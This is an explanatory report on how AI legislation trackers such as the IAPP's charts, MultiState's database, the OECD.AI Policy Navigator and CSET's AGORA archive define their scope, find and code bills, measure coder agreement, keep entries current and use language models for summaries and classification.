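# How AI legislation trackers are built, maintained and used

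## What AI legislation trackers are and who runs them

An AI legislation tracker is a maintained database of bills, laws or policies on artificial intelligence. Each entry describes an instrument, meaning any written governance document, such as a bill, statute, regulation, technical standard or national strategy. A typical entry gives the jurisdiction, the number or title, the current status and a link to the official text. Most trackers also classify the content, for example by the kind of AI system a bill covers or the organisations it would bind. Professional associations, lobbying firms, law firms, universities and intergovernmental bodies publish trackers.

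Each legislature posts its bills on its own website and in its own format. The IAPP, a membership association for people who work in privacy and AI governance, covers only a narrow class of American state bills in its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), but the tracker still links to the separate websites of some two dozen legislatures. Lawmakers in all 50 states introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, the public tracker of the government relations firm MultiState.

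Legislatures also don't sort their bills by whether they concern AI. The University of Denver team behind the Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data's *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker* downloaded the session files that Plural Policy, a nonpartisan aggregator, collects from every state legislature. The files contained more than 1.4 million bills, and the team had to search titles and texts for AI vocabulary to find the relevant ones. The files also had no standard label for how far a bill had advanced, so the team took that information from the AI legislation lists of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL).

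### How a state bill becomes law

Each state legislature has its own calendar and procedure, but the IAPP uses the same six stages for all of them. An imaginary state senate bill can illustrate these stages.

The bill is *introduced* once it has reached the senate floor but no committee has taken it up. It is *in committee* while senate committees hold hearings and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. If the senate passes it, the bill moves to the state's house of representatives and is *in cross chamber*. It is *in cross committee* while house committees consider it. It has *passed* once both chambers have approved it, and the IAPP lists it as *signed* once the governor signs it into law.

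On average, less than 15% of bills become law, according to MultiState. Its *2026 Legislative Session Dates* explains that most of the rest stall rather than being voted down. Many states set a crossover deadline, the date by which a bill must leave its first chamber. A bill that misses it is usually dead, but legislators have ways around the deadline. In Iowa, they can send a stalled bill to the appropriations or the ways and means committee, both of which are exempt. Washington State exempts bills that officials certify as necessary to implement the budget.

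Most dead bills have no official event to record, so whoever maintains a tracker has to infer from the calendar that they have died. The IAPP lists inactive bills under a separate heading, which in early March 2026 held only two, both from New Mexico, whose 30-day session had closed on 19 February.

In most states, a bill becomes law even if the governor doesn't sign it. MultiState counts only eleven states where the governor can block a bill by not signing it after the legislature has adjourned. A legislature may also override a veto, in some states as late as the next regular session. *Enacted* is therefore a safer word than "signed" for any bill that has formally become law.

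A law's content may still change after it is signed. The IAPP listed New York's AB 6453B among its signed laws with a note that amendments would follow under an agreement with the governor. An enacted law may also not be in effect yet. Colorado enacted its AI law, SB 205, in 2024, but lawmakers passed another bill in 2025 to postpone its effective date to June 2026.

### Carry-over and companion bills

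Most state legislatures work in two-year sessions that open in odd-numbered years. In some of those states, a carry-over rule lets an unfinished bill remain active in the second year, and this can include a bill that missed its deadlines in the first. Hawaii has such a rule, so its SB 59, a 2025 bill, appeared on the IAPP's list of active bills for 2026 alongside bills introduced that winter. Without carry-over, the sponsor has to introduce a new bill, and a tracker gains a second entry for what may be the same proposal.

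MultiState publishes two different counts of the states that let bills carry over from the first year of a session to the second. Its tracker page gives 23 of the 44 states that entered the second year of a session in 2026. The state-by-state chart in its *2027 Legislative Session Dates*, which covers 2026 despite its title, marks 25. Checking each state's rule is safer for anyone building a tracker than relying on either total.

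Companion bills are near-identical bills that legislators introduce in both chambers to pass one law. Legislators use them mainly for speed, since both chambers can work at the same time, but also because one bill may still pass if the other fails. For *Which State Legislatures Allow Companion Bills?*, Barnes asked legislatures, clerks' offices and research libraries about the practice on behalf of the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. Barnes's table lists 38 states that allow companion bills, including Tennessee, which requires one for every bill. Six states forbid them, and in another five they are technically possible but rare, discouraged or informal. Nebraska has only one chamber, so it has neither companion bills nor the IAPP's two "cross" stages.

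Companion bills often come to differ, because either chamber may amend its version, and both chambers must then agree on a single text. A tracker has to treat the pair as one item or two. The IAPP puts companions in a single row, as with Florida's SB 482 and HB 1395. In *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), MultiState merged New York's pairs in its list of enacted laws but left them separate in its list of introduced bills. Trackers also can't assume that a pair yields only one law, since Barnes found that Rhode Island can enact both bills.

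### Trackers for compliance and for lobbying

The IAPP organises its state chart around what a law would require of an organisation, which is what a compliance officer wants to know. A letter shows the type of AI system a bill covers, such as F for foundation models (large general-purpose models) or D for automated decision-making. Twelve columns cover different kinds of duty, including risk assessments, staff training, labelling and outside audits. In each column, the IAPP enters a 1 if the duty falls on deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their business), a 2 for developers, who build the systems, and a 3 for distributors. The row for California's SB 53 has an F and three 2s, so a hospital that only uses AI tools can quickly see that those duties fall on developers.

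The IAPP first published this tracker in May 2024. The web version, IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024), adds a map and a public directory of enacted laws with their effective dates. The IAPP warns there that the wording of bills varies widely, so the same mark in two rows may not mean the same obligation. The chart leaves out bills that bind only government, bills that set up task forces and laws for a single sector, and in March 2026 it listed only eight signed laws. It omits Illinois's HB 1806, which restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy, although a company that offers therapy by chatbot would need to know about that law.

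For other countries, the IAPP publishes the *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, which works differently. In January 2026 it covered 29 jurisdictions, with four columns of prose for each: AI-specific laws and policies, the relevant authorities, other relevant laws, and the wider context. Argentina's entry, for example, covers a 2024 bill modelled on the EU's AI Act, the country's data protection law (tagged as in force), and plans to supply data centres with nuclear power. This format suits a lawyer who needs a first briefing on an unfamiliar country, but it is much less useful for counting or comparing because readers can't filter free prose. Simpson, Denney and colleagues, who compile the tracker, state that it covers a subset of jurisdictions and does not list every initiative. Only IAPP members can open the full web version.

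Law firms publish trackers for the same compliance market, but these are generally narrower in scope. Epstein Becker Green (2026) covers enacted state laws on consumer transparency, health care and employment, while BCLP's *US state-by-state AI legislation snapshot* covers only bills that would directly affect businesses. Some trackers, such as The Fashion Law's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* for brands and retailers, serve a single industry.

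MultiState has worked for large companies, trade associations and nonprofits since 1984. Its advertisement for a *Manager / Director, Strategic Government Relations* lists tracking, advocacy campaigns and a network of lobbyists among its services. Lobbying clients need to hear of a bill while there is still time to change or stop it, and missing a relevant bill harms them far more than being alerted to an irrelevant one. So the firm's paid product, as MultiState's *State Legislative and Regulatory Tracking* describes it, gives each client a custom database and a policy expert who reads bills with that client in mind. It covers all 50 states, Congress, Canada and Puerto Rico.

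The free tracker on MultiState.ai, a state-by-state map of bills, is a by-product of this work. The firm says it combines many clients' views of what counts as "AI-related" and sorts them internally into dozens of subtopics. Bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and budget items for AI education all count. This breadth probably makes the tracker more useful for early warning but less useful as a guide to binding rules. In November 2025, MultiState's analysts found that only 26 of the 136 laws on the year's enacted list at the time placed specific mandates (requirements to do or refrain from something) on private developers or deployers.

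### Trackers for governments and for researchers

The NCSL, which the Denver team used for bill status, is a bipartisan organisation whose users are legislators. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), the NCSL describes its job as providing research and technical help to the lawmakers and staff of the states and territories, and advocating for the states within the federal system. A legislator drafting a bill wants to see what colleagues elsewhere have tried, and so needs wide coverage of the states rather than a chart of corporate duties. The Denver researchers drew about 2,600 distinct state bills, from 2019 onwards, from five NCSL sources. They use the NCSL both to check their own keyword search and as the best available indication of which bills have moved forward. This makes the NCSL something of a reference point for other trackers, which can repeat its omissions.

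The Policy Navigator covers the AI policies of national governments. It is part of OECD.AI, the AI policy platform of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* reported that it had over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations at launch. By 2026 it had 2,297 initiatives and 1,091 documents, according to OECD.AI's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*. Some of that growth came from OECD staff collecting missing initiatives before they released the toolkit, which helps officials find policies to learn from. They did this so that every type of policy would have examples from several regions.

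The word "initiative" matters, because the Navigator's entries extend well past legislation to strategies, public bodies and training programmes. Anyone can browse them with filters. The fields are few and general, as an entry in *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) shows: category, type of initiative, status, start year, whether it is binding, and who added and last updated the entry. (The entry in question is for the database itself. A national contact point added it in July 2025, an OECD analyst updated it that December, and the overview still read "To be determined".)

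Governments supply much of the content. Each participating country has a contact point who submits initiatives, and OECD analysts and the contact points check the record of each one. The OECD does not assess whether a policy works. It also avoids grading or ranking countries, as officials requested when it consulted them on the toolkit. Doing otherwise would be hard for an intergovernmental body that depends on its members for data. Because submissions are voluntary, coverage depends on whether ministries are willing to submit initiatives and have the staff to do so. OECD.AI's *AI Policy Toolkit* page says that examples from lower-income and non-OECD countries can be too few.

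AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is for people who want to analyse the documents themselves. It is a project of the Emerging Technology Observatory, part of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Users can search it online by keyword, jurisdiction or theme, and CSET publishes how its analysts screen and annotate documents. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) is a 37-megabyte download containing the text, a summary and metadata for every document. Each version is numbered (1.30.0 in June 2026), so researchers can cite the exact one they used.

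When AGORA held a little over 600 documents, its makers described it as skewed towards US law and planned to add more from the American states and from China. The collection has since passed 1,000 documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes it as strongest on federal material, covering most laws and regulations enacted or proposed since 2020 and the majority of executive orders. That paper builds on an MIT project that recoded the AGORA documents, scoring each from 1 to 3 on how fully it covers each of 24 kinds of AI risk and 14 sectors of the economy. Such work needs the full text of every document in one place, which AGORA provides, while the texts behind the IAPP's chart are spread across two dozen websites.

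## Deciding what to include, finding it and classifying it

### Scope rules

Every tracker needs a scope rule, a written test for which legal instruments belong in it. Searching for the word "AI" is not an adequate test, because lawmakers include AI in bills on health insurance, rents, policing and school budgets.

MultiState uses a very broad rule for which bills to include. It counts bills on self-driving cars, study committees and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test AI products under relaxed requirements, as well as "right to compute" bills, which protect access to computing power. Under such a rule, a bill to pay for AI lessons counts as much toward the total as one that requires developers to publish safety plans.

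The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, tracks only bills that could directly or indirectly affect how companies develop or use AI. Its report, *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), leaves out bills that mention AI in passing and updates to criminal statutes. It also excludes whole subjects that seldom produce duties for companies, such as elections, housing, agriculture and public education. It includes bills on government agencies if their requirements would probably affect private vendors. This rule makes a considerable difference to the results, because about 30% of the 210 bills tracked in 2025 focused on government use of AI.

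The IAPP's state chart is narrower still. It has no exception for vendors, and it leaves out every law that covers a single sector. New York City's Local Law 144 and Illinois's Public Act 103-0804 are both missing because they apply only to employment, although the IAPP concedes that such laws have important implications for many businesses. The chart also excludes government-only bills, which removes even more. *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, from the University of Florida, found that public-sector governance was the year's most common theme, with 223 bills. AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing*, from the same project, reports that this was a fifth of the year's AI bills. A compliance officer doesn't need these bills, but someone using the chart to judge what states are doing about AI would miss the most common theme.

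A tracker can include bills broadly and also mark a narrower set. In its report on Colorado, the University of Denver centre CAID (2026) counts 108 AI-related bills and marks 38 of them as "core", meaning that AI is their primary subject. This requires one extra decision per bill and lets each user choose which total to work with. It is probably the best design for a new tracker with more than one kind of reader.

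AGORA covers more kinds of instrument than the state trackers, so its scope rule can't depend on who a bill would bind. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, the 2024 paper on how the archive works, admit documents that "directly and substantively" address the development, deployment or use of AI. They acknowledge that this wording needs judgement, so they give their screeners heuristics:

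- A document doesn't address AI substantively if AI appears only in text without legal effect, such as the "findings of Congress" at the start of a bill or the explanatory text that accompanies a new federal regulation.
- A document can qualify without the term "artificial intelligence". Machine learning, machine autonomy and algorithmic decision-making generally count, which brings in self-driving cars and synthetic media.
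- Laws that predate modern machine learning generally stay out, even if they are broad enough to apply to AI.

Of AGORA's exclusions, leaving out general law has the largest consequences. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to employers who discriminate by algorithm as well as in person, but AGORA doesn't include it. AGORA also leaves out securities regulation and the common law of torts such as negligence for the same reason. Arnold and colleagues argue that the body of general law relevant to AI is potentially unbounded, and that people can dispute whether any given statute belongs in it. A tracker that tried to include all of it would have no clear boundary and would never be finished.

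That's a good reason, but it still leaves out older general laws that apply to AI. AGORA partly makes up for this by including newer documents that apply an old law to AI, such as a regulation or guidance on how the Civil Rights Act treats racially discriminatory systems. Where no agency has written such guidance, a search may return nothing about a practice that is already illegal. The IAPP's global tracker gives general laws their own column, which is manageable in short prose briefings but would be much harder in an archive that codes every document in full.

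### Finding the instruments

AGORA's staff look for candidates by hand and by rerunning saved searches on larger databases. Their sources include Congress.gov for federal bills, the Federal Register for federal regulations, other trackers such as the IAPP's and the OECD's, and researchers' informal lists on single topics. One person then applies the scope rule to each candidate, with advice from colleagues in difficult cases. Arnold and colleagues hoped to move to two screeners if they had the staff.

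Once a document is included, the screener finds the authoritative text, usually on a legislature's or agency's site, and takes the title and dates from there. This keeps errors in other lists out of AGORA's records, but it doesn't catch bills that those lists missed.

Saved queries can also miss bills because of their wording. A law on "automated employment decision tools" may never mention artificial intelligence, so the search terms have to be broad, which brings in many irrelevant bills. Searching broadly still makes sense because a screener can reject an irrelevant bill in a few minutes but will see no sign of a bill that every query missed.

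The OECD relies instead on national contact points, officials who are also the Policy Navigator's primary audience, according to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. They read the local language and can report initiatives that no search of a legislative database would find. But a ministry has little reason to report a programme it has abandoned, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a country has few policies or a contact point too busy to report them. The OECD planned to simplify the submission form and to import initiatives from a project on the EU's coordinated AI plan. A tracker that covers both laws and programmes would do well to search databases for the laws and ask officials about the programmes.

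Some laws, such as the annual National Defense Authorization Act, are massive and mostly unrelated to AI, with AI provisions scattered through them. AGORA calls such a law a "package" and splits it into separate documents, each a section or subsection on one AI matter. Otherwise a single entry would carry the codes for every AI provision in the act, and a reader couldn't tell which code applied to which passage. Because one defence act can produce many documents, a count of AGORA's federal documents overstates the number of statutes.

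AGORA has leaned towards US federal documents since its launch. In July 2024, 140 of its 168 fully annotated documents were federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. Arnold and colleagues had started with adopted federal law, and close human reading is slow, so other material came later. Federal documents are also easier to collect, since two official services cover most of them, while state documents come from fifty legislatures. Language and background also contributed, as the interface is in English and Arnold and colleagues all worked at American universities.

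AGORA still leans toward federal documents by design. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, its staff aim to add federal laws and regulations within a few months, but they collect state and foreign documents ad hoc and warn that these may not be representative. For example, only eight of the 18 AI laws that California enacted in 2024 were in AGORA when the staff wrote *Exploring California's 2024 AI Bills in AGORA*.

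Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* describes the legislative documents it analyses as focused on national security. Splitting defence acts into several documents presumably adds to this emphasis, so a researcher who wants to know which sectors Congress cares about should count statutes as well as documents.

### Classifying them

Coding means assigning an instrument to defined categories. AGORA has 77 codes, which fall into five domains:

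| Domain | What the codes record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Features of AI systems that make harm more likely | Bias |
| Harms | Consequences that the document aims to prevent | Harm to physical health or safety |
| Governance strategies | Means of acting on AI | Evaluation |
| Incentives | Reasons to comply | Access to business opportunities |
| Application domains | Sectors that the document addresses | Transportation |

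Most codes have a detailed definition in the codebook, and the more complex ones also have sample text and keywords. The entry for *bias*, for example, quotes a law that forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool without a bias audit in the past year, and lists "fairness" and "unequal" among the words to look for. Annotators code only the operative text, meaning the parts with legal or practical effect. They code what it states or clearly and directly implies, and ignore anything unrelated to AI. A document can have any number of codes. In May 2024 the median was eight and the highest was 43, which is why AGORA now codes most documents segment by segment.

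The IAPP sorts duties into twelve columns under four headings: governance, transparency, assurance and individual rights. AGORA applies its *evaluation* code to documents that either require or encourage evaluations. The IAPP marks only what a bill requires, and it separates an organisation's own assessments from third-party reviews.

Utah's SB 149, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, is in both trackers. It requires certain licensed professionals, such as mental health providers, to tell consumers without being asked that they are interacting with AI. Under the IAPP's definitions, this requirement belongs in the labelling and notification column, which includes up-front notice that a system is in use. The act's row has a G for generative AI and a single entry, "1,2", which marks the duty as applying to both deployers and developers.

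In AGORA, the same provision fits *disclosure*, a governance strategy that covers exchanges of information between a party familiar with an AI system and a third party. It arguably also fits *transparency*, a risk factor that covers whether affected people can get relevant information about a system. Neither code records who must provide the information. AGORA separately flags whether a document applies mainly to government, but that flag doesn't distinguish a therapist from the company that built the chatbot.

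Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* explains that SB 149 also created a state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory", where companies can pilot AI systems under negotiated limits. The IAPP has no column for either, but AGORA's governance strategies include the creation of institutions and of pilots and testbeds, so a legislator looking for a model to copy could find the act under those strategies.

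The Future of Privacy Forum assigns each bill one category based on its primary focus. The category shares therefore add up to 100%, unlike AGORA's, but a chatbot bill with a major privacy section counts only under the theme the analyst thinks is the main one.

### One year, counted several ways

Counts for 2025 vary widely with these choices. MultiState tracked 1,208 state bills, of which 145 became law. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 AI laws, plus 37 on data centres. The NCSL tracked 589 bills on private-sector AI, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* found 386 AI bills of all kinds.

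| Source | What it counts | Introduced | Enacted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | AI-related bills, broadly defined | 1,208 | 145 | All of 2025 |
| Brennen | AI laws, without data centres | – | 159 | All of 2025 |
| NCSL, in IAPP | Private-sector AI bills, including territories | 589 | – | 2025 |
| Brookings | State AI bills | 386 | – | To 20 October 2025 |
| Gluck and colleagues | Bills that could affect private-sector AI | 210 | 11 signed, 9 awaiting a decision | To October 2025 |
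| IAPP | Cross-sector laws that bind private organisations | – | 8 | All years to 3 March 2026 |

Only four of the IAPP's eight laws date from 2025 (California's SB 53, New York's AB 6453B, Texas's HB 149 and Utah's SB 226), so its count is further from the other figures than it looks. The number of AI laws that the states enacted in 2025 is therefore 4, 159 or something in between, depending on the scope rule.

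Trackers that describe their scope in similar terms can still report very different counts. The NCSL and the Future of Privacy Forum both describe their bills in terms of the private sector, but the NCSL has almost three times as many, a gap too large for a few territories to explain. NYU's total is higher than MultiState's, even though MultiState uses a very broad definition, and readers can't work out why because Brennen's article doesn't give a rule for which bills are in scope. Data centre bills make the difference harder to explain, because Brennen counts them separately, while MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026) includes proposed data centre moratoriums among the AI-related bills that Texas lawmakers have filed for 2027.

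A broad count becomes more informative once someone sorts it. MultiState did this for the bills it had tracked by 21 November 2025. Of the 1,136 bills that lawmakers had introduced, 136 had become law:

- 65 restricted the creation or distribution of deepfakes.
- 19 placed mandates only on public bodies.
- 26 contained no mandate at all. One of these set up a study task force, for example.
- 26 placed specific mandates on private developers or deployers.

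The last group makes up 19% of the laws and about 2% of the bills. Even there, MultiState classed only five laws as broad. Most of the others concern one profession or use, such as a Nevada law that stops utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in a disaster. The proportions barely moved by the end of the year, when MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* found private-sector mandates in 28 of 144 laws. (The tracker page has 145, and MultiState doesn't explain the difference.)

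The figure of 26 still depends on judgement. A Texas law, SB 441, requires websites to remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request. MultiState acknowledges that this is a mandate on websites but doesn't count the law among the 26. It also leaves out Utah's SB 226, which places a duty on deployers according to the IAPP's chart. SB 226 amended SB 149 and narrowed some of its original disclosure duties, so MultiState may not have regarded it as a new mandate.

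MultiState gives the passage rate as 10%, but 136 out of 1,136 is 12%. The true rate is probably a little higher, because MultiState counts a pair of New York companion bills as two bills when they are introduced but as one law if the proposal is enacted. If New York lawmakers introduced each of 100 proposals in both chambers and enacted ten, MultiState would record 200 bills and ten laws, a rate of 5% instead of 10%. The national effect is smaller because most bills come from other states. If 100 of the 1,136 bills were duplicates from New York pairs, counting each pair once would raise the rate from 12% to 13%. A tracker can avoid the problem by counting pairs the same way at both stages.

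Assigning a law to a year can also be difficult. Two of the Virginia laws on MultiState's 2025 list were signed in 2024 because they belonged to a session that spanned both years.

The 2026 totals depend heavily on the date. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cites an NCSL count of more than 800 bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C., by 20 March. Around June, as most sessions were ending, Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) put the number at more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. Engine, which advocates for startups, doesn't say what it counts as an AI bill, so it would be risky to read its total as growth from MultiState's 1,208.

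Brennen's comparison is safer because it uses one method for both years. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 data centre laws. By the same date in 2025, 39 states had enacted 121 AI laws and 27 data centre laws. The 2026 figures are a minimum for the year because California had not enacted any AI laws by 1 July. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that the state's governor had signed several by 15 September and had more to decide on.

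Counts agree much better when the subject is narrow. For chatbot bills introduced in 2026, Engine has close to 100, Brennen has more than 100, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) has nearly 100. Some of these counts may share a source, but deciding whether a bill is about chatbots is also much easier than deciding whether it is about AI.

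## Checking and updating entries, and the people who do it

### Checking the coding

Two people read every AGORA document before its record counts as complete. An annotator decides which of the 77 codes apply, then a validator reviews the whole document and discusses any disagreements with the annotator. According to Arnold and colleagues, the project's leaders resolve disputes using set procedures. Staff alternate between the two roles so that no one person's habits shape all the first drafts. They also keep a searchable file of past questions and answers, which helps them treat similar cases alike.

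The public dataset also contains unfinished records, because staff add a document as soon as they have screened it. The Emerging Technology Observatory marks the records that a validator has checked, and anyone counting codes should filter out the rest.

Only one person screens each candidate document. The annotator and the validator both read every admitted document and may notice one that should have been rejected, but nobody looks again at the documents the screener rejects. The screening errors that remain are therefore mostly omissions.

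With little extra work, a colleague can estimate how many documents were wrongly rejected by rereading a random sample of them. Suppose a screener has rejected 500 candidates. If a colleague rereads 50 of them at random and finds two that belong in the tracker, about 20 of the 500 probably do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample of twelve rejected instruments, which lets outsiders check the screening.

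In most trackers, a blank could mean that a law doesn't exist or that nobody has looked for it. Schwab and colleagues also distinguish between the two. They record a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher has searched a fixed list of official sources and an outside expert has reviewed the results, and otherwise enter "coverage uncertain".

### Measuring agreement

To test their process, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate annotator-validator pairs and compared the finished codes. Agreement averaged 0.83 on a measure called Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement on individual codes ranged from 0.43 to 1.

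The simple percentage of matching answers would be a poor measure, because most codes rarely apply. The average document had about ten of the 77 codes, so someone who never applied any code would still be right about 87% of the time. AC1 corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. For two raters and a yes/no code, the formula is:

AC1 = (pa − pe) / (1 − pe), where pe = 2π(1 − π)

Here pa is the observed agreement, pe is the agreement expected by chance, and π is the average share of "yes" answers. Cohen's kappa, an older measure, has the same form but a different pe. When both raters answer "yes" equally often, kappa's pe is π² + (1 − π)².

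The two measures can give very different results for a rare code. Here is an invented case with 100 documents:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 2 | 4 |
| **Rater A: no** | 4 | 90 |

The raters agree on 92 documents, so pa is 0.92. Each says yes to six, so π is 0.06.

- For AC1, pe = 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, which gives (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91.
- For kappa, pe = 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, which gives (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.

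Kappa defines chance agreement as how often two people would agree if each answered at random at their usual rate. Two people who each say no 94% of the time would agree by chance on 89% of documents, so 92% agreement counts as barely better than chance. AC1 assumes that raters guess only on hard documents, and its formula treats few documents as hard when nearly all the answers are the same. If the code applied to half the documents, both measures would put chance agreement at 0.5 and give the same score.

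Researchers often prefer Gwet's measures for lopsided data. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) uses a weighted version because it is more robust than kappa when some categories are rare. But AC1 can be high even when raters disagree about the "yes" answers, which are the ones people search for. In the example, at least one rater said yes to ten documents, but both said yes to only two of them. A tracker should publish the four counts for each code as well as a coefficient.

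AGORA's published figures also seem to be mislabeled. Arnold and colleagues report an average of 91.4 and a minimum of 71.4 for another measure, Guilford's g. For a yes/no code, g is 2pa − 1, where pa is the proportion of agreement, and it can never be higher than AC1. A minimum g of 71.4% is therefore inconsistent with a minimum AC1 of 0.43. The 91.4 and 71.4 are probably plain percentages of agreement (15 documents out of 21 is 71.4%). Converting them to g gives 0.83 and 0.43, the same figures reported as AC1. If this explanation is right, the 0.83 is Guilford's g, and the true AC1 is somewhat higher.

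The test also covered only 21 documents, so one changed answer moves a code's raw agreement by almost five percentage points. The test predates AGORA's switch to coding most documents segment by segment, and it didn't cover screening. A researcher who relies on a single code should recode a sample by hand.

### Keeping entries up to date

An entry can be correct when someone writes it and wrong a month later. The main causes call for different fields:

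| Event | How the entry goes wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The codes describe an earlier text | Which version the annotator coded, and its date |
| Veto | The bill still shows as passed, or as dead while an override is possible | Date of the veto and deadline for an override |
| Delayed effective date | Readers take "enacted" to mean "in force" | Effective date in its own field, with earlier dates kept |
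| Death without a vote | The bill stays "in committee" indefinitely | End of the session and whether the bill carries over |

Every entry also needs a last-checked date, separate from the date of its last change. Without one, a reader who sees that a bill's entry hasn't changed since February can't tell whether the bill has stalled or the staff have stopped checking it.

AGORA has three statuses: proposed, enacted and defunct. "Enacted" includes laws that have not yet taken effect, and AGORA has no field for the effective date, so Colorado's AI law would have kept the same status when lawmakers postponed it. AGORA records when staff retrieved each text, but the Emerging Technology Observatory warns that these copies may be out of date, especially for bills that were still moving through Congress when staff retrieved them.

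AGORA's records change as annotators and validators work through them, so the same search may return different results a month later. The Emerging Technology Observatory also publishes archived, numbered releases that stay fixed, so others can repeat an analysis on the same data. But a release is out of date as soon as the next bill advances, and new federal documents can take a few months to appear.

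The Future of Privacy Forum updates its chatbot tracker every Thursday. It can do this partly because the tracker includes only bills that have passed at least one chamber. That suits a company preparing for likely laws, but a lobbyist who wants to change a bill in its first committee would hear about it too late.

Readers can often spot a stale entry by checking it against the legislative calendar. If a tracker in April 2026 showed a New Mexico bill as still in committee, the entry was out of date, because the session had closed on 19 February. Readers can also look up a recent event with a known date. Schwab and colleagues found that South Africa withdrew its Draft National AI Policy in April 2026, so if a tracker still lists the policy as pending, its maintainers haven't updated that entry since.

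Anything built on a copy of a tracker is only as current as that copy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which displays the results of MIT's recoding of AGORA, uses a copy of the archive from 23 March 2026. That copy is twelve weeks older than version 1.30.0, released on 16 June, so the map can't reflect anything that AGORA's staff added or corrected in between. MIT does print the copy's date, so readers can judge how current the map is.

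Documentation can contain errors too. AGORA's documentation says the column "Primarily applies to the public sector" marks documents that primarily apply to the private sector or civil society. A user who trusted the name could get the opposite of what they wanted, so it helps to open a few records before filtering on any field.

### Using language models

After screening, AGORA's staff use a commercial language model to draft summaries of each document and each of its segments. They mark each draft as machine output until an annotator reviews it, and users can filter out unreviewed drafts. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes the summaries as generally reliable but gives no error rate. Humans still assign the codes, though the staff may later use models to suggest them.

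The MIT team used a language model to do the classifying. Its pilot, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The team then picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran it on more than 950 documents. A six-document pilot is enough to rule out a poor model but too small to measure accuracy on 24 kinds of risk, many of which rarely come up.

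The pilot listed "governance failure" as one of the most covered risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative later withdrew this conclusion because it found that the model tended to mark the risk as covered wherever a text used the language of governance, which almost every law does. A document should count only if it addresses how governance might fail. The team is still working on a systematic validation and relies on spot checks in the meantime.

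The most detailed test of models on state law, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), asked three AI research tools 1,647 yes/no questions about state unemployment insurance statutes. The correct answers came from a survey that attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend over six months compiling. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%.

- Westlaw AI, a commercial product, scored 58%.
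- Lexis+ AI, also commercial, scored 64%.
- STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped to build, scored 83%.

The researchers then checked STARA's apparent errors against the statutes. In 181 cases, STARA had found a provision that the survey didn't list. STARA was right in 135 of these, and the attorneys had missed the provision. Correcting the answers raised STARA's score to 92%. The commercial tools didn't get the same full review, so their scores aren't comparable with this one. In a sample of 47 cases where Westlaw AI had listed a provision that the survey didn't, only five were real provisions.

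This suggests that trackers could use a model to look for what people have missed. The errors left by AGORA's single screener are omissions, and people can quickly check a model's suggestions if it cites the exact provision. But STARA also missed relevant provisions, because the keyword filters the researchers used to save computing time sometimes removed those with unusual wording before the model could process them.

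STARA also presented old rules as current. It reported that Michigan calculates benefits from weekly wages, citing a provision that is still in the state's code but applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. The question didn't specify whether expired provisions should count. A tracker's instructions to a model should therefore give a date. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), for example, sets 1 May 2026 as the reference date for its 110 test questions on the EU's AI Act.

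A model with access to a tracker can still give wrong answers. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system built on 947 AGORA documents and tested on 300 policy questions. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was 58% accurate without the documents and between 56% and 61% accurate with them, depending on the set-up. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, was 78% accurate without web search. When AGORA lacked a recent document, the system often retrieved an older, related one and gave a confident wrong answer. It also sometimes applied one country's rules to another because the wording was similar.

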